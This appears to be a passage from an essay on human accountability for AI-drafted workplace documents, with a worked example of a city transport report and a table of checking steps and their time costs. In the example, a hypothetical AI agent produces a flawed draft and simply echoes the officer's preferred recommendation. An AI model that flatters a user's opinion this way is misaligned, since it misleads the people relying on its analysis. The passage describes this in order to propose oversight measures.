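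An organisation can name one person who answers for each document, whether a person or an AI drafted it. This could help because Wiles and colleagues found that, in some firms, managers assigned themselves less responsibility when a draft came from an "AI employee". If a communications team's weekly bulletin carries the line "Responsible: Priya Shah", Shah has to answer for its errors, including any the agent made. Naming a person also settles who is responsible, a question that led some of the teams studied by Vishwarupe and colleagues to abandon systems that worked.

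No experiment has tested whether naming a person as responsible for the work makes people check more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* mentions research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results, but that finding is about how they felt about the work. Naming someone may not be enough, because the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment each reviewed the documents alone and still missed most of the planted errors.

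The person named as responsible for a document needs time to check it, access to its sources and the authority to send it back. Without these, naming someone mainly decides in advance who will be blamed for errors. An employee who approves forty AI reports a day can't read them all, even if her name is on each one. Limiting the number of documents per person would help, although the organisation would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

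### One report from start to finish

Suppose Nadia, a city transport officer, has to write a four-page report on whether to keep a free bus pass for under-18s. She has passenger counts, a survey of families and the budget, and she hopes the city will keep the pass. If she gives an AI agent the files and tells it her opinion, it produces a fluent draft with these problems:

- It credits the pass with a 12% rise in trips, though a new school opened on the busiest route that year.
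- It says 70% of families support the pass, but the survey only asked families who already had one.
- It leaves the lost fares out of the cost.
- It recommends keeping the pass, as Nadia hoped, and never considers a half-price version.

The table shows where each measure could help. The times are assumptions.

| When | What Nadia does | What it could reveal | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the assistant | Writes half a page with her own options and reasons | The half-price pass | 20 |
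| When the plan appears | Says what one step assumes | The new school | 5 |
| When the draft appears | Checks its 12 figures against the sources | The survey's limited sample | 36 |
| While revising | Looks at an overlap display | How much of the recommendation is the assistant's | 5 |
| Before signing | Explains the report to her director without reading from it | The lost fares | 15 |

Together these take 81 minutes, and each could fail. The question about assumptions only helps if she picks the step about passenger numbers and remembers the school. Checking the figures won't reveal the lost fares, because a missing cost leaves no figure to check. Noticing the omission takes somebody who knows what a bus budget should contain, which is why she has to explain the report to a person who can ask about it. A warning about the assistant's values would probably do little, since the assistant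 is repeating her own opinion.

If she had only half an hour, she could take 17 minutes to question the plan and check the four figures the recommendation depends on, then spend the rest with the director. She could skip the overlap display, which might show her whose words she was using but not whether they were true.
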